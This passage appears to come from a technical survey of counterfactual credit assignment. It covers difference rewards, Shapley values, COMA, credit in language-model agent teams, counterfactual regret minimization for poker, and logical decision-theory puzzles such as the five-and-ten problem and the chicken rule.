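The default may be staying idle, which amounts to removing the agent. Agent i's action cannot change the second score, which uses the default in its place. So if the others' actions stay the same, any change that raises agent i's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels whatever the other agents contribute independently of agent i. In the example with 100 agents, the difference reward is 1 for working and 0 for staying idle, so one trial of each is enough to compare them.

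Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a problem about visits to a bar in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest version, 60 agents each pick one night of the week, and the total enjoyment on a night with x visitors is x × e^(−x/3), which is highest with three visitors. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6, compared with about 3.4 if the agents spread out evenly. Agents that cared only about their own enjoyment would spread out to avoid crowded nights. With difference rewards, a fourth visitor on a quiet night gets −0.05, because the night would have been slightly better without it. The same agent would get almost 0 on the crowded night, so it does better by going then.

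In their experiments, agents rewarded with the team's score did worse than agents given well-chosen difference rewards, and the gap widened when each agent had to attend on more nights. The best default was an average action, a seventh of a visit to each night. Staying at home was a fairly good default, but attending every night was a poor one when the agents' real choices covered only a few nights.

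Wolpert and Tumer also derived a version that needs no default. It subtracts the team's expected score over all the actions agent i might have taken, and under mild approximations it has the least noise of any difference reward. But that expectation depends on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns from the reward, so the reward changes too. They avoided this by using a fixed default.

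### What changing one agent at a time misses

Suppose agents 1 and 2 both cover task A, agent 3 covers task B, and the score is the number of tasks covered, which is 2. Removing either agent 1 or agent 2 leaves the score at 2, because the other still covers A. Removing agent 3 lowers it to 1. The difference rewards are therefore 0, 0 and 1, although removing agents 1 and 2 together would lower the score by 1.

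An alternative is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the amount by which an agent raises the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one by one. Agent 1 adds a point only if it joins before agent 2, which happens in half the orders.

| Agent | Task | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.5 |
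| 3 | B | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 2 |

The agents' Shapley values add up to the team's score, so they suit questions such as how to divide a bonus. Calculating them exactly can require scoring every possible subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and over a million for twenty.

The zeros correctly measure what the team would lose if one agent stopped and the others carried on. They are also useful for learning, because they show that agent 1 could leave A without any loss. If there is an uncovered task C, agent 1's difference reward for moving there is 1. But agent 2 gets the same signal. If both move, A is uncovered and the score stays at 2, instead of rising to 3 as it would if only one moved.

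One-at-a-time comparisons can also miss an improvement. Suppose a crate is worth a point only if two agents lift it together. If neither is lifting, one agent starting alone would gain nothing, so the difference reward for lifting is 0 for both. Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee is that no single agent can raise the score when every agent has made the best choice given what the others are doing, but a pair still might.

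Difference rewards also keep some of the noise from other agents. Agent 1's reward for covering A is 0 if agent 2 is also there and 1 otherwise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, rewards can't be both perfectly aligned with the team's score and completely free of other agents' influence.

### Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients

Calculating a difference reward requires the score of a team that never existed. With a formula for the score, as in the bar problem, this is easy. Otherwise it takes a simulator, and a separate simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a critic. Their method, COMA, trains one critic Q to estimate the team's return from the full state and the actions of all agents. The advantage of agent i's action is

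advantage of agent i = Q(s, all actions taken) − sum over i's possible actions u of πᵢ(u) × Q(s, same actions, with i's replaced by u)

The sum is agent i's baseline, which averages over the agent's own policy and keeps its teammates' actions fixed. Suppose agent 1 covers A and C half the time each, and the critic has learned the correct scores. With agent 2 at A and agent 3 at B, agent 1's baseline is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Covering A has an advantage of −0.5, and covering C has +0.5. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the action agent 1 took, it adds no bias to the policy gradient. COMA can therefore average over the agent's current policy, even though averaging this way made Wolpert and Tumer's reward keep changing.

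The COMA critic takes the teammates' actions as part of its input and has one output for each of agent i's actions. For five agents with ten actions each, that means ten outputs, whereas a network with one output for every combination of actions would need an impractical 100,000. A single pass through the critic gives all ten values needed to calculate the baseline. Agents need the critic only during training. Afterwards, each acts on its own observations.

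Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. An agent could see only as far as its unit could shoot, and all agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. The researchers ran 35 trials of each method. The table gives the average percentage of battles won:

| Battle (units on each side) | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Central critic, state value only | Central critic, ordinary advantage | COMA | Hand-written rule |
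|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Comparing COMA with a method that used the ordinary advantage isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline. That method also estimated values for joint actions, but its baseline was the state value, which averages over all agents' actions. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher, though in the smallest battle the margin was within the uncertainty of the results. In the mixed battle, COMA won less often than units following a simple rule to advance and attack one enemy at a time.

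### Criticism and stronger baselines

Without a baseline, a policy gradient that uses a central critic can have extra variance that grows in proportion to the number of agents. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that COMA's baseline removes this dependence on team size, but that variance from the agent's own exploration remains. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions with values of 2, 1 and 100 and probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. COMA's baseline is the probability-weighted average of these values, 11.7. The baseline that minimizes variance gives more weight to rare actions and comes to about 44, which reduces the variance from 1015 to 673. In their experiments, the new baseline improved COMA on StarCraft battles.

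*Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes holding teammates' actions fixed. If agent 2 covers A half the time, the credit COMA gives agent 1 for being at A depends on what agent 2 happened to do that round. The paper proposes averaging over the teammates' actions as well. A method in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves teammates' actual actions out of its predictor's input, though the paper describes counterfactual baselines as still widely used.

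Other methods soon overtook COMA on StarCraft. *SMIX(λ)* (2019) reports that COMA failed on maps with unequal sides or mixed units. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that QMIX, which combines the agents' separate values into a team value, learned faster and performed better than COMA.

A wider comparison was even less favourable to COMA. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) ran eleven methods on cooperative tasks and ranked COMA among the worst overall. On seven maps where agents have to gather food together, COMA's average return was never above 0.03, while MAA2C, which uses a central state value and no separate credit for each agent, achieved at least 0.52 on six of them. They used default settings for both methods, so tuning might narrow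 the gap. COMA was competitive on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks.

Foerster and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where the method with only a state value did worse than COMA. One possible reason for the difference is that COMA's critic has to estimate the value of combinations of actions that the team has rarely or never tried. A state value avoids this difficulty, as Foerster and colleagues acknowledge. Giving each agent separate credit may also matter less than they expected. *SMACv2* (2022), a harder set of StarCraft battles, found that MAPPO, a popular method with a central critic, performed almost identically to a version in which every agent learned independently.

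### When teammates would have reacted

Comparing one agent's possible actions requires an assumption about what the other agents do. COMA holds fixed the actions that the teammates took at the same moment but lets their later actions differ, and its critic estimates the average result. If the agents choose without seeing one another's current choices, this estimate describes what would happen if only agent i acted differently.

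The difference reward assumes that an agent's teammates would act the same without it, which is doubtful when they can see its action and respond before the score is final. Suppose task A is worth 3 points and task B is worth 1. Agent 1 takes A, and agent 2 sees this and takes B, for a score of 4. If we remove agent 1 and keep agent 2 at B, the score drops to 1, so agent 1's difference reward is 3. But without agent 1, agent 2 would have taken A and the team would have scored 3, so agent 1's presence added only 1 point.

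Wolpert and Tumer knew about this problem. Their definition requires the subtraction to reset everything that agent i's action affects, including the later actions of others. In the bar experiments, they assumed that an agent's action had no effect on what the others did, so they didn't need to predict how the others would have behaved.

Another difficulty is that teammates may still be learning. The value of covering C was correct if agent 2 stayed at A, but agent 2's policy may change in the same update. If both agents run the same program, like the two robots at their forks, a change in the program's output would change both agents' actions.

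### Teams of language models

Language-model agents often work in sequence, so the assumption that teammates don't react is false. One model may write a plan, a second solve the problem from the plan, and a third check the answer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, note that a shared reward can encourage free-riding in such teams. Their method, CCPO, compares the team's result with its result when one agent is removed. In tests on mathematics problems with one model thinking and another solving, CCPO often improved accuracy, but the gains varied across models and data sets.

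Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent also changes what the next agent reads. For example, a solver may receive an empty message instead of a plan, which may never happen in normal work. They prove that this shifts the credit of every possible message at that point by the same amount, and that more trials don't reduce the error. The ranking of those messages stays correct, but comparisons between different agents can be wrong.

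C3 replaces an agent's message instead of deleting it, applying VinePPO's restarts to a team. The same agent writes several alternative messages, and the later agents continue from each one to the end, so they can respond differently to each. The baseline for each alternative is the average reward of the others, as in RLOO.

Chen and colleagues could therefore check a critic against actual outcomes. They used a planner and a solver, and took the average outcome of 16 new continuations of each message as a reference. C3 with four continuations ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 to the reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. The correlation between two such references was only 0.73, so C3 was close to the limit of the test.

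They then trained the pair with each kind of credit. On a set of 500 competition problems, C3 reached 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 74.5 percent for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3 percent for one that uses a critic. On two sets where all the methods scored above 90 percent, C3 was at most 0.2 percentage points ahead of the shared-score method.

C3 is harder to use in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and compared how C3 ranked alternative first messages in each. With the same number of continuations per message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the choice of first message made almost no difference to the final result. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*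 (2026), the computation C3 needs also grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. The survey lists C3 as its only example of counterfactual credit for individual messages.

The method also requires a record of everything that could affect the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee if something outside the record affects the run, such as a website that an agent has already changed.

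C3 changes one message at a time, so even with perfect restarts it can give both agents zero credit for a success, as with agents 1 and 2 at task A. Suppose a checker corrects every mistake the solver makes. Any alternative solution then leads to the right answer, so the solver's message gets a credit of 0. If the solution was already right and the checker would have approved it in any case, the checker's message also gets 0.

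## How do poker programs value decisions they did not reach?

Although poker players have opposite interests and hide their cards from one another, the programs that learned to beat strong human players value an action much as COMA does, by changing one player's choice while keeping the other players' policies fixed. But the programs are given the rules of the game, so they can calculate what would follow from any choice without trying it.

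### Positions that a player can't tell apart

Kuhn poker, invented by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, uses three cards marked 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, leaving the third unseen. Player 1 passes or bets one more chip, then player 2 also chooses to pass or bet. Passing after a bet is a fold, which loses the pot, and betting after a bet is a call. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 gets a second turn to fold or call. After two passes or a call, the higher card wins. The loser loses one chip after two passes or a fold, and two after a call.

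A player with the 2 doesn't know whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3. In game theory, an information set is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart. The player has to use the same policy (game theorists say strategy) at every position in the set. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player.

An information set resembles a state, except that the odds of the hidden positions in it depend on the opponent's policy. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 and faces a bet. If player 2 bets only with the 3, calling loses two chips. If player 2 bets with every card, calling breaks even on average, because player 2 is as likely to have the 1 as the 3. While player 2 is still learning, calling therefore has no fixed value for repeated trials to converge on.

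### Values for positions that the player avoids

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). It rests on the counterfactual value of an action a in an information set:

counterfactual value of a = sum over the positions h in the set of [probability that the cards and the other players lead to h] × [player's expected payoff from h after taking a]

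After action a, all players follow their current policies. The first factor leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had deliberately played to reach the information set.

Suppose both players choose at random with equal probabilities, and player 1 has the 2, has passed, and faces a bet. The chance that player 1 is dealt the 2 and player 2 the 1 is 1/6, and player 2 then bets half the time, so that position has a weight of 1/12. The position where player 2 holds the 3 has the same weight. Folding loses one chip in both positions, so its counterfactual value is −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the 1 and loses two against the 3, so its counterfactual value is 0.

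The calculation doesn't use the probability that player 1 passed on the first turn. If player 1 always bet instead, play would never reach this information set, but its values would still be −1/6 and 0. The greedy learner that never picked up the $10 bill had no such value because it could learn only from the actions it took.

The values of unreached decisions matter because how good an early action is depends on what the player would do later. An ordinary best response, a policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent, can include bad choices at positions it never reaches, because those choices don't affect its earnings. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) describes a stricter version, the counterfactual best response, which also makes the best choice at positions that the player's own earlier actions rule out.

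### Turning regrets into a policy

The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who loses with rock against paper has a regret of $1 for paper, which would have drawn, and $2 for scissors, which would have won.

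Under regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. A player whose totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors next plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. If scissors then loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If no total is positive, the player usually gives all actions equal probabilities.

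CFR applies this rule separately at every information set. In each iteration, it computes the counterfactual values under the current policies and subtracts their average under the player's own policy to get the regrets. It then adds the regrets to the running totals and uses regret matching to set the next policies. When it stops, it outputs the average of all the policies it has used.

### One iteration of Kuhn poker

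In the first iteration, both players choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 has the 1 and bets. Player 1 wins one chip if player 2 folds and loses two if player 2 calls, so betting earns −0.5 chips on average. If player 1 passes instead, player 2 also passes half the time, and player 1 loses one chip at the showdown. The other half of the time, player 2 bets and player 1 folds or calls at random, losing one chip or two, for an average of −1.5. Passing therefore earns −1.25 chips on average.

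The current policy earns the average of the two, −0.875. Betting earns 0.375 more than that. Player 1 has this card with probability 1/3, so the regret for betting is 0.375 × 1/3 = 1/8. The table gives the same calculation for all six of player 1's information sets:

| Player 1's situation | Weight | Average payoff for passing or folding | Average payoff for betting or calling | Regret for betting or calling | Next probability of betting or calling |
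|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the 1, first turn | 1/3 | −1.25 | −0.5 | +1/8 | 100% |
| Has the 2, first turn | 1/3 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +1/8 | 100% |
| Has the 3, first turn | 1/3 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1/8 | 100% |
| Has the 1, faces a bet | 1/6 | −1 | −2 | −1/12 | 0% |
| Has the 2, faces a bet | 1/6 | −1 | 0 | +1/12 | 100% |
| Has the 3, faces a bet | 1/6 | −1 | +2 | +1/4 | 100% |

The regret for passing or folding is the same number with the opposite sign. Player 2's regrets, calculated the same way, produce a policy that bets after every pass, folds the 1 to a bet, and calls with the 2 or 3.

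In the second iteration, player 1 always bets on the first turn and so never faces a bet after passing. CFR's policy still specifies calling with the 3 in that situation. Since player 2 now bets after every pass, passing with the 3 would earn two chips. Betting would earn 1.5 on average, because player 2 folds the 1. Passing therefore has a regret of (2 − 1.5) × 1/3 = 1/6, which raises its total regret from −1/8 to +1/24, while the total for betting stays at 1/8. The next policy passes with the 3 a quarter of the time as a trap, although player 1 has never played a hand that way against this opponent.

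In the second iteration, betting with the 1 now loses two chips every time, because player 2 calls with either card it could have. The next policy bets with the 1 only 3/8 of the time, down from always.

### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

The policy can keep jumping like this from one iteration to the next, so the average policy matters more than any single one. To compute the average, CFR weights each iteration's policy at an information set by the probability that the player's own earlier choices led there. After two iterations, for example, the average policy for facing a bet with the 2 is still to call half the time. The second iteration's policy always calls, but it gets no weight because it never passes on the first turn. Neller and Lanctot say the role of the average is the point about CFR that people most often misunderstand.

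A player's overall regret is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned against the opponent's whole sequence of policies and what the player actually earned. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the average overall regret per iteration is no greater than the sum of the positive average regrets at the player's information sets. CFR can therefore reduce regret at each information set separately. With regret matching, after T iterations,

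average overall regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker, the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, or about 33.9/√T. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 chips would take about 11.5 million iterations, but CFR usually converges much faster than the bound implies.

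A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if player 1 earned an average of u per iteration, player 2 earned −u. If both players also have an average regret of at most ε, no policy of player 1 could earn more than u + ε against player 2's average policy, and no policy of player 2 could earn more than −u + ε against player 1's average policy. Player 1's average policy therefore earns at least u − ε against any policy of player 2, including the average one, so player 1 could gain at most 2ε by switching. The same holds for player 2, so the average policies approach an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

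With three or more players, each player's regret still shrinks, but there is no longer a single opponent whose payoff is −u, so the proof fails. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees less, because players who follow different equilibria can all do badly. Neller and Lanctot give the example of Monica and Gary, who want to go out together, but she prefers the cinema and he prefers football. Going to either one together is an equilibrium, but if she goes to the cinema and he goes to the football, they spend the evening apart. This game has two players but isn't zero-sum, and games with more players can have the same problem. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, note that regret minimization has still found competition-winning policies for games with more players.

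### Playing against someone who knows the policy

In Kuhn poker, a bluff with the 1 succeeds only if player 2 folds the 2. If player 2 always folded it, player 1 would lose half a chip on average by bluffing, less than the one chip lost by passing and then folding. In equilibrium, player 2 calls with the 2 a third of the time. Bluffing then breaks even against the 2 and loses two chips to the 3, for an average loss of one chip. Passing loses the same amount, so player 1 gains nothing by knowing how often player 2 calls.

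Exploitability is how much an ideal opponent could win from a policy. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players take turns going first, no opponent can do better than tie on average against a policy with zero exploitability. This holds even if the opponent knows the policy's probabilities, but not if they can predict its random choices. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third will tie on average against an opponent who knows this, but would always lose to one who knew the next move.

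Neller and Lanctot point out that regret matching can be exploited in live play, because an opponent who understands the method could track the same regrets, work out the next policy and counter it before the player adjusts. Programs therefore usually run counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in advance and play the average policy.

An equilibrium policy is safe, but it can earn less than other policies against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors with one-dollar bets, if an opponent plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each, the equilibrium policy breaks even on average, while always playing paper would earn an average of 10 cents a round. But a player who always picks paper is easy to exploit once the opponent notices. The equilibrium guarantee also assumes an opponent who is trying to win the player's chips, so it doesn't cover a predictor that pays people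 for being the kind of player who would pass up money.

### How counterfactual values relate to action values

Srinivasan and colleagues show that the two kinds of value differ only by a scaling factor:

action value = counterfactual value / probability that the cards and the other players lead to the information set

In the table, calling a bet with the 3 has an action value of 2 and a counterfactual value of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, where 1/6 is the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to that decision. Likewise, the regret for an action in one iteration is its advantage multiplied by this probability. In a deterministic environment with a single agent, the probability is 1, so the action value and the counterfactual value are equal.

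Scaling never changes which action looks best within one iteration, but it affects the running totals, because iterations count for more when the opponent's policy is more likely to lead to the information set. If the opponent's policy never leads there, the action value is undefined (0/0). This happens in the second iteration of the Kuhn example, in which player 1 always bets. Player 2's information sets after a pass have a weight of zero, so CFR adds nothing to their regrets and leaves player 2's policy there unchanged. The updates resume in the third iteration, when player 1 passes again. Counterfactual values thus cover positions that the player's own policy avoids, but not those that the other players' policies rule out.

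Srinivasan and colleagues also explain why the Q-learning target fails here. It relies on a Markov environment, but in a game with hidden information, the best action at one information set generally depends on the policies at others. CFR therefore calculates payoffs through to the end of the game instead.

They then used this relation to design policy gradient methods that learn from play without a model of the game. On Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker, these methods approached equilibrium about as fast as, or faster than, an earlier model-free method. But after correcting their original theorems, they had no guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero.

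### Sampling and neural networks

Full CFR visits every position in every iteration, which is impossible in a large game, so Zinkevich and colleagues sampled the cards instead. Their simplified version of limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, had 1.65 × 10¹² positions, but each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its strategy was already close to equilibrium in the simplified game.

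Monte Carlo CFR samples part of the game and divides each sampled regret by the probability of sampling it, so the estimates are right on average. One popular version, external sampling, tries all of one player's actions but samples one action for the opponent and one outcome for the cards. Sampling only one complete hand at a time also works, but the program has to weight results by the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, which causes the same noise as importance sampling in off-policy evaluation.

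Sampling saves time but still requires a table of regrets. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced the table with a neural network in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. Their method, Deep CFR, stores sampled regrets in memory. After each round of sampling, it trains a network from scratch to predict the average regret for each action, then applies regret matching to the predictions to get the next policy. A second network learns the average policy.

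On a shortened form of hold'em with over a billion information sets, Deep CFR, using networks with 98,948 weights, outperformed neural fictitious self-play, in which each player learns a best response to the opponent's average past play. But because Deep CFR generalizes from sampled to unsampled hands, the theoretical limit on its average regret shrinks with more iterations to an amount that depends on the network's prediction error, rather than to zero. Deep CFR also needs a perfect simulator of the game for its sampling, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) points out.

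### From limit hold'em to the methods of 2026

Programs based on CFR achieved the main poker milestones. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues' program beat all four of the 2006 competition programs they tested it against. In 2015, researchers essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, which has about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it was the first non-trivial hidden-information game played competitively by people to be essentially solved. The calculation used CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero after each iteration, so the policy can try an action again after one iteration in which it does well. In ordinary CFR, an action that did badly for a long time must first gain enough regret to cancel a large negative total.

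*Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that DeepStack and Libratus then reached expert or superhuman level in two-player no-limit hold'em, that Pluribus did so with more players, and that CFR remains the reference for measuring poker agents based on language models.

Recent research mostly makes the method faster. In a test on a small endgame, the solver in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reached about a seventh of the exploitability of an established open-source program in the same time. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to search for better rules for adding up regrets and turning them into policies. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) investigates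 why updating the two players in turn is faster in practice than updating them together.

CFR's advantage is less clear when a program uses a neural network to learn from play. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. ESCHER, the only method based on CFR, was uncompetitive in all five. PPO and two other policy gradient methods did best, with stronger than usual incentives to keep their policies random. Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one CFR-based method, limited each run to 10 million steps, and used mostly similar games. They still call CFR the gold standard for solving games with a table instead of a neural network.

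### A known game and opponents held fixed

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) can calculate what would happen at a position nobody has reached because it has the complete game tree, meaning every possible sequence of cards and actions, with the payoffs. If the tree is wrong, so are the values. To make hold'em manageable, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together and solved the simplified game. The resulting values were right for that game, but not necessarily for full hold'em. An ideal opponent restricted to the simplified game could have won only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand from their best policy, but one who could tell the grouped hands apart might have won more. Policies from larger versions with finer groups did consistently better in the full game.

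The calculation also needs the other players' policies. CFR has these exactly because it sets the policy for every player, and it changes them only after computing the values in each iteration. An opponent in the tree can react to a player's action, for example by betting after a pass. But the opponent's policy is the same whichever action is being valued, so a counterfactual value doesn't include any response to the player's policy. The opponent's policy adjusts only in the next iteration, and averaging the policies over many iterations leads to an equilibrium.

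Playing hands would be a slow substitute for calculating values from the game tree. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that it would take over a million hands to be 95 percent certain that one player is ahead of another when the true advantage is a hundredth of a small bet per hand. A program without the tree has to learn from played hands, and it again needs to explore.

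## Does forced exploration cure false beliefs about untaken actions?

A few random trials correct the greedy learner's false belief about the $10 bill, because the learner only lacks data. Researchers have also tried forced exploration on agents that reason about their own programs, whose false beliefs can come from logic rather than missing data.

### How an agent proves that the $10 is worthless

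The proof-searching agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring more. This rule causes trouble because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Demski and Garrabrant let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument has four steps:

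1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof that the $5 brings more, so it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the agent's program and the rules of the choice, and the formal system can reason about both, so it can prove this.
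4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

More thinking time doesn't help. An agent with very little time would miss the proof and take the $10 by default.

This happens partly because the program takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that looked for any proofs about the two bills, shortest first, would take the $10, because the true values are easy to prove. But if the environment is harder to analyse, the proofs of the true values get longer, while the spurious proofs stay about the same length.

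The argument also depends on what the agent knows about itself. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied an agent that searches for each action's value separately. To complete the Löb argument, this agent must know that it would find a proof of "the $10 brings $0" before a proof of "the $10 brings $10".

An agent can misjudge an action it doesn't expect to take even if it allows for a small chance that a hardware failure will make it take that action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that is nearly certain to take the left path. It reasons that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could send it right, and that a damaged agent would do other harmful things, so it goes left. Its value for the right path is well defined, but it reflects the harm the agent expects from being damaged.

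### Acting against any proof

An early remedy was to make the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Slepnev (2011) published a version that he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing actions, the agent looks for such a proof in its formal system, and if there is one, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule.

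Suppose the system proved that taking the $10 brings $0. It can also prove from the rules that taking the $10 brings $10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so the system would prove that too. But the chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore never proves the spurious statement. The agent finds only the true values and takes the $10, without ever having to apply the chicken rule.

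The method also works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is a program that runs the agent's own code. The system can then prove that leaving the open box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000, and the chicken rule excludes proofs of any other payoff for either choice. For this result, Slepnev gave the agent an oracle, an idealized device that determines whether any statement is provable.

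Benson-Tilsen proved that for a class of simple agents that know their search order, the only strategy that guarantees the best action is to look first, for every action, for a proof that it leads to the best conceivable outcome. This amounts to the chicken rule. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its program might delete the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities.

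### Bets that nobody has to pay

Most agents can't prove what their actions will lead to, so they have to estimate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and refines them over time. These statements include the results of long calculations and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

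The probabilities are like prices in a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the traders are simple programs with different betting strategies. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can grow its winnings without limit while risking only a limited amount. If the prices didn't reflect a simple pattern in which statements are true, a trader could exploit the pattern, so the prices come to reflect it.

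An agent can use these prices to value its actions:

probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 bill = price of "takes the bill and gets $10" / price of "takes the bill"

If the agent almost certainly won't take the bill, both prices are close to zero and their ratio can be almost anything. For example, prices of 0.000001 and 0.0001 give a probability of 1 percent. A trader that knows better can buy the cheaper share, but the share pays nothing because the agent leaves the bill alone, so nobody can profit by correcting the error.

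*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a market in which a false belief about an untaken action lasts forever. One trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are called off if their condition fails. It correctly bets that the $5 bill is worth $5 if the agent takes it, and falsely bets that the $10 bill is worth nothing if the agent takes that one. The agent takes the $5, which cancels the second bet, so the trader keeps its money for the next round.

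The greedy Q-learner that never picked up the $10 was in the same position, but its 0 was just a starting value. The market's false value persists even if other traders have good reasons to think the bill is worth $10. Futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by conditional betting markets, could have the same weakness because it also cancels bets on rejected policies. A June 2025 comment on the post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* cites *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

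It is less clear how far the example shows a weakness of logical induction itself. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat says that an inductor that gives proven statements a probability of 1 and keeps its probabilities logically consistent would solve this particular problem. The real concern is with cases where the agent can't prove what an action will lead to. Another post, *passing troll bridge* (2018), argues that Garrabrant's construction fails even for the original algorithm, because once a proof appears that the $10 bill pays $10, a small trader can buy any number of shares in that statement and overwhelm the rich one.

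### How exploration settles the bets

Garrabrant's proposed fix follows the chicken rule. The agent takes any action whose market probability is below epsilon, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected value. If epsilon is 1 percent and the market is almost sure that the agent won't take the $10, the agent takes it. The rich trader's bet then counts, and it loses. The agent converges to taking the $10 on all but at most 1 percent of turns, for an average of at least $9.95 per turn.

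According to Demski and Garrabrant, forced exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise traders could bet separately on "takes the $10 while exploring" and "takes the $10 deliberately", and the second kind of bet would still never count. An epsilon-greedy Q-learner avoids this because its table has a single entry for taking the $10, whether the agent was exploring or chose it deliberately. If its state included a signal that it was about to explore, it would have two entries and would never correct the one for deliberate choices.

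### Troll Bridge

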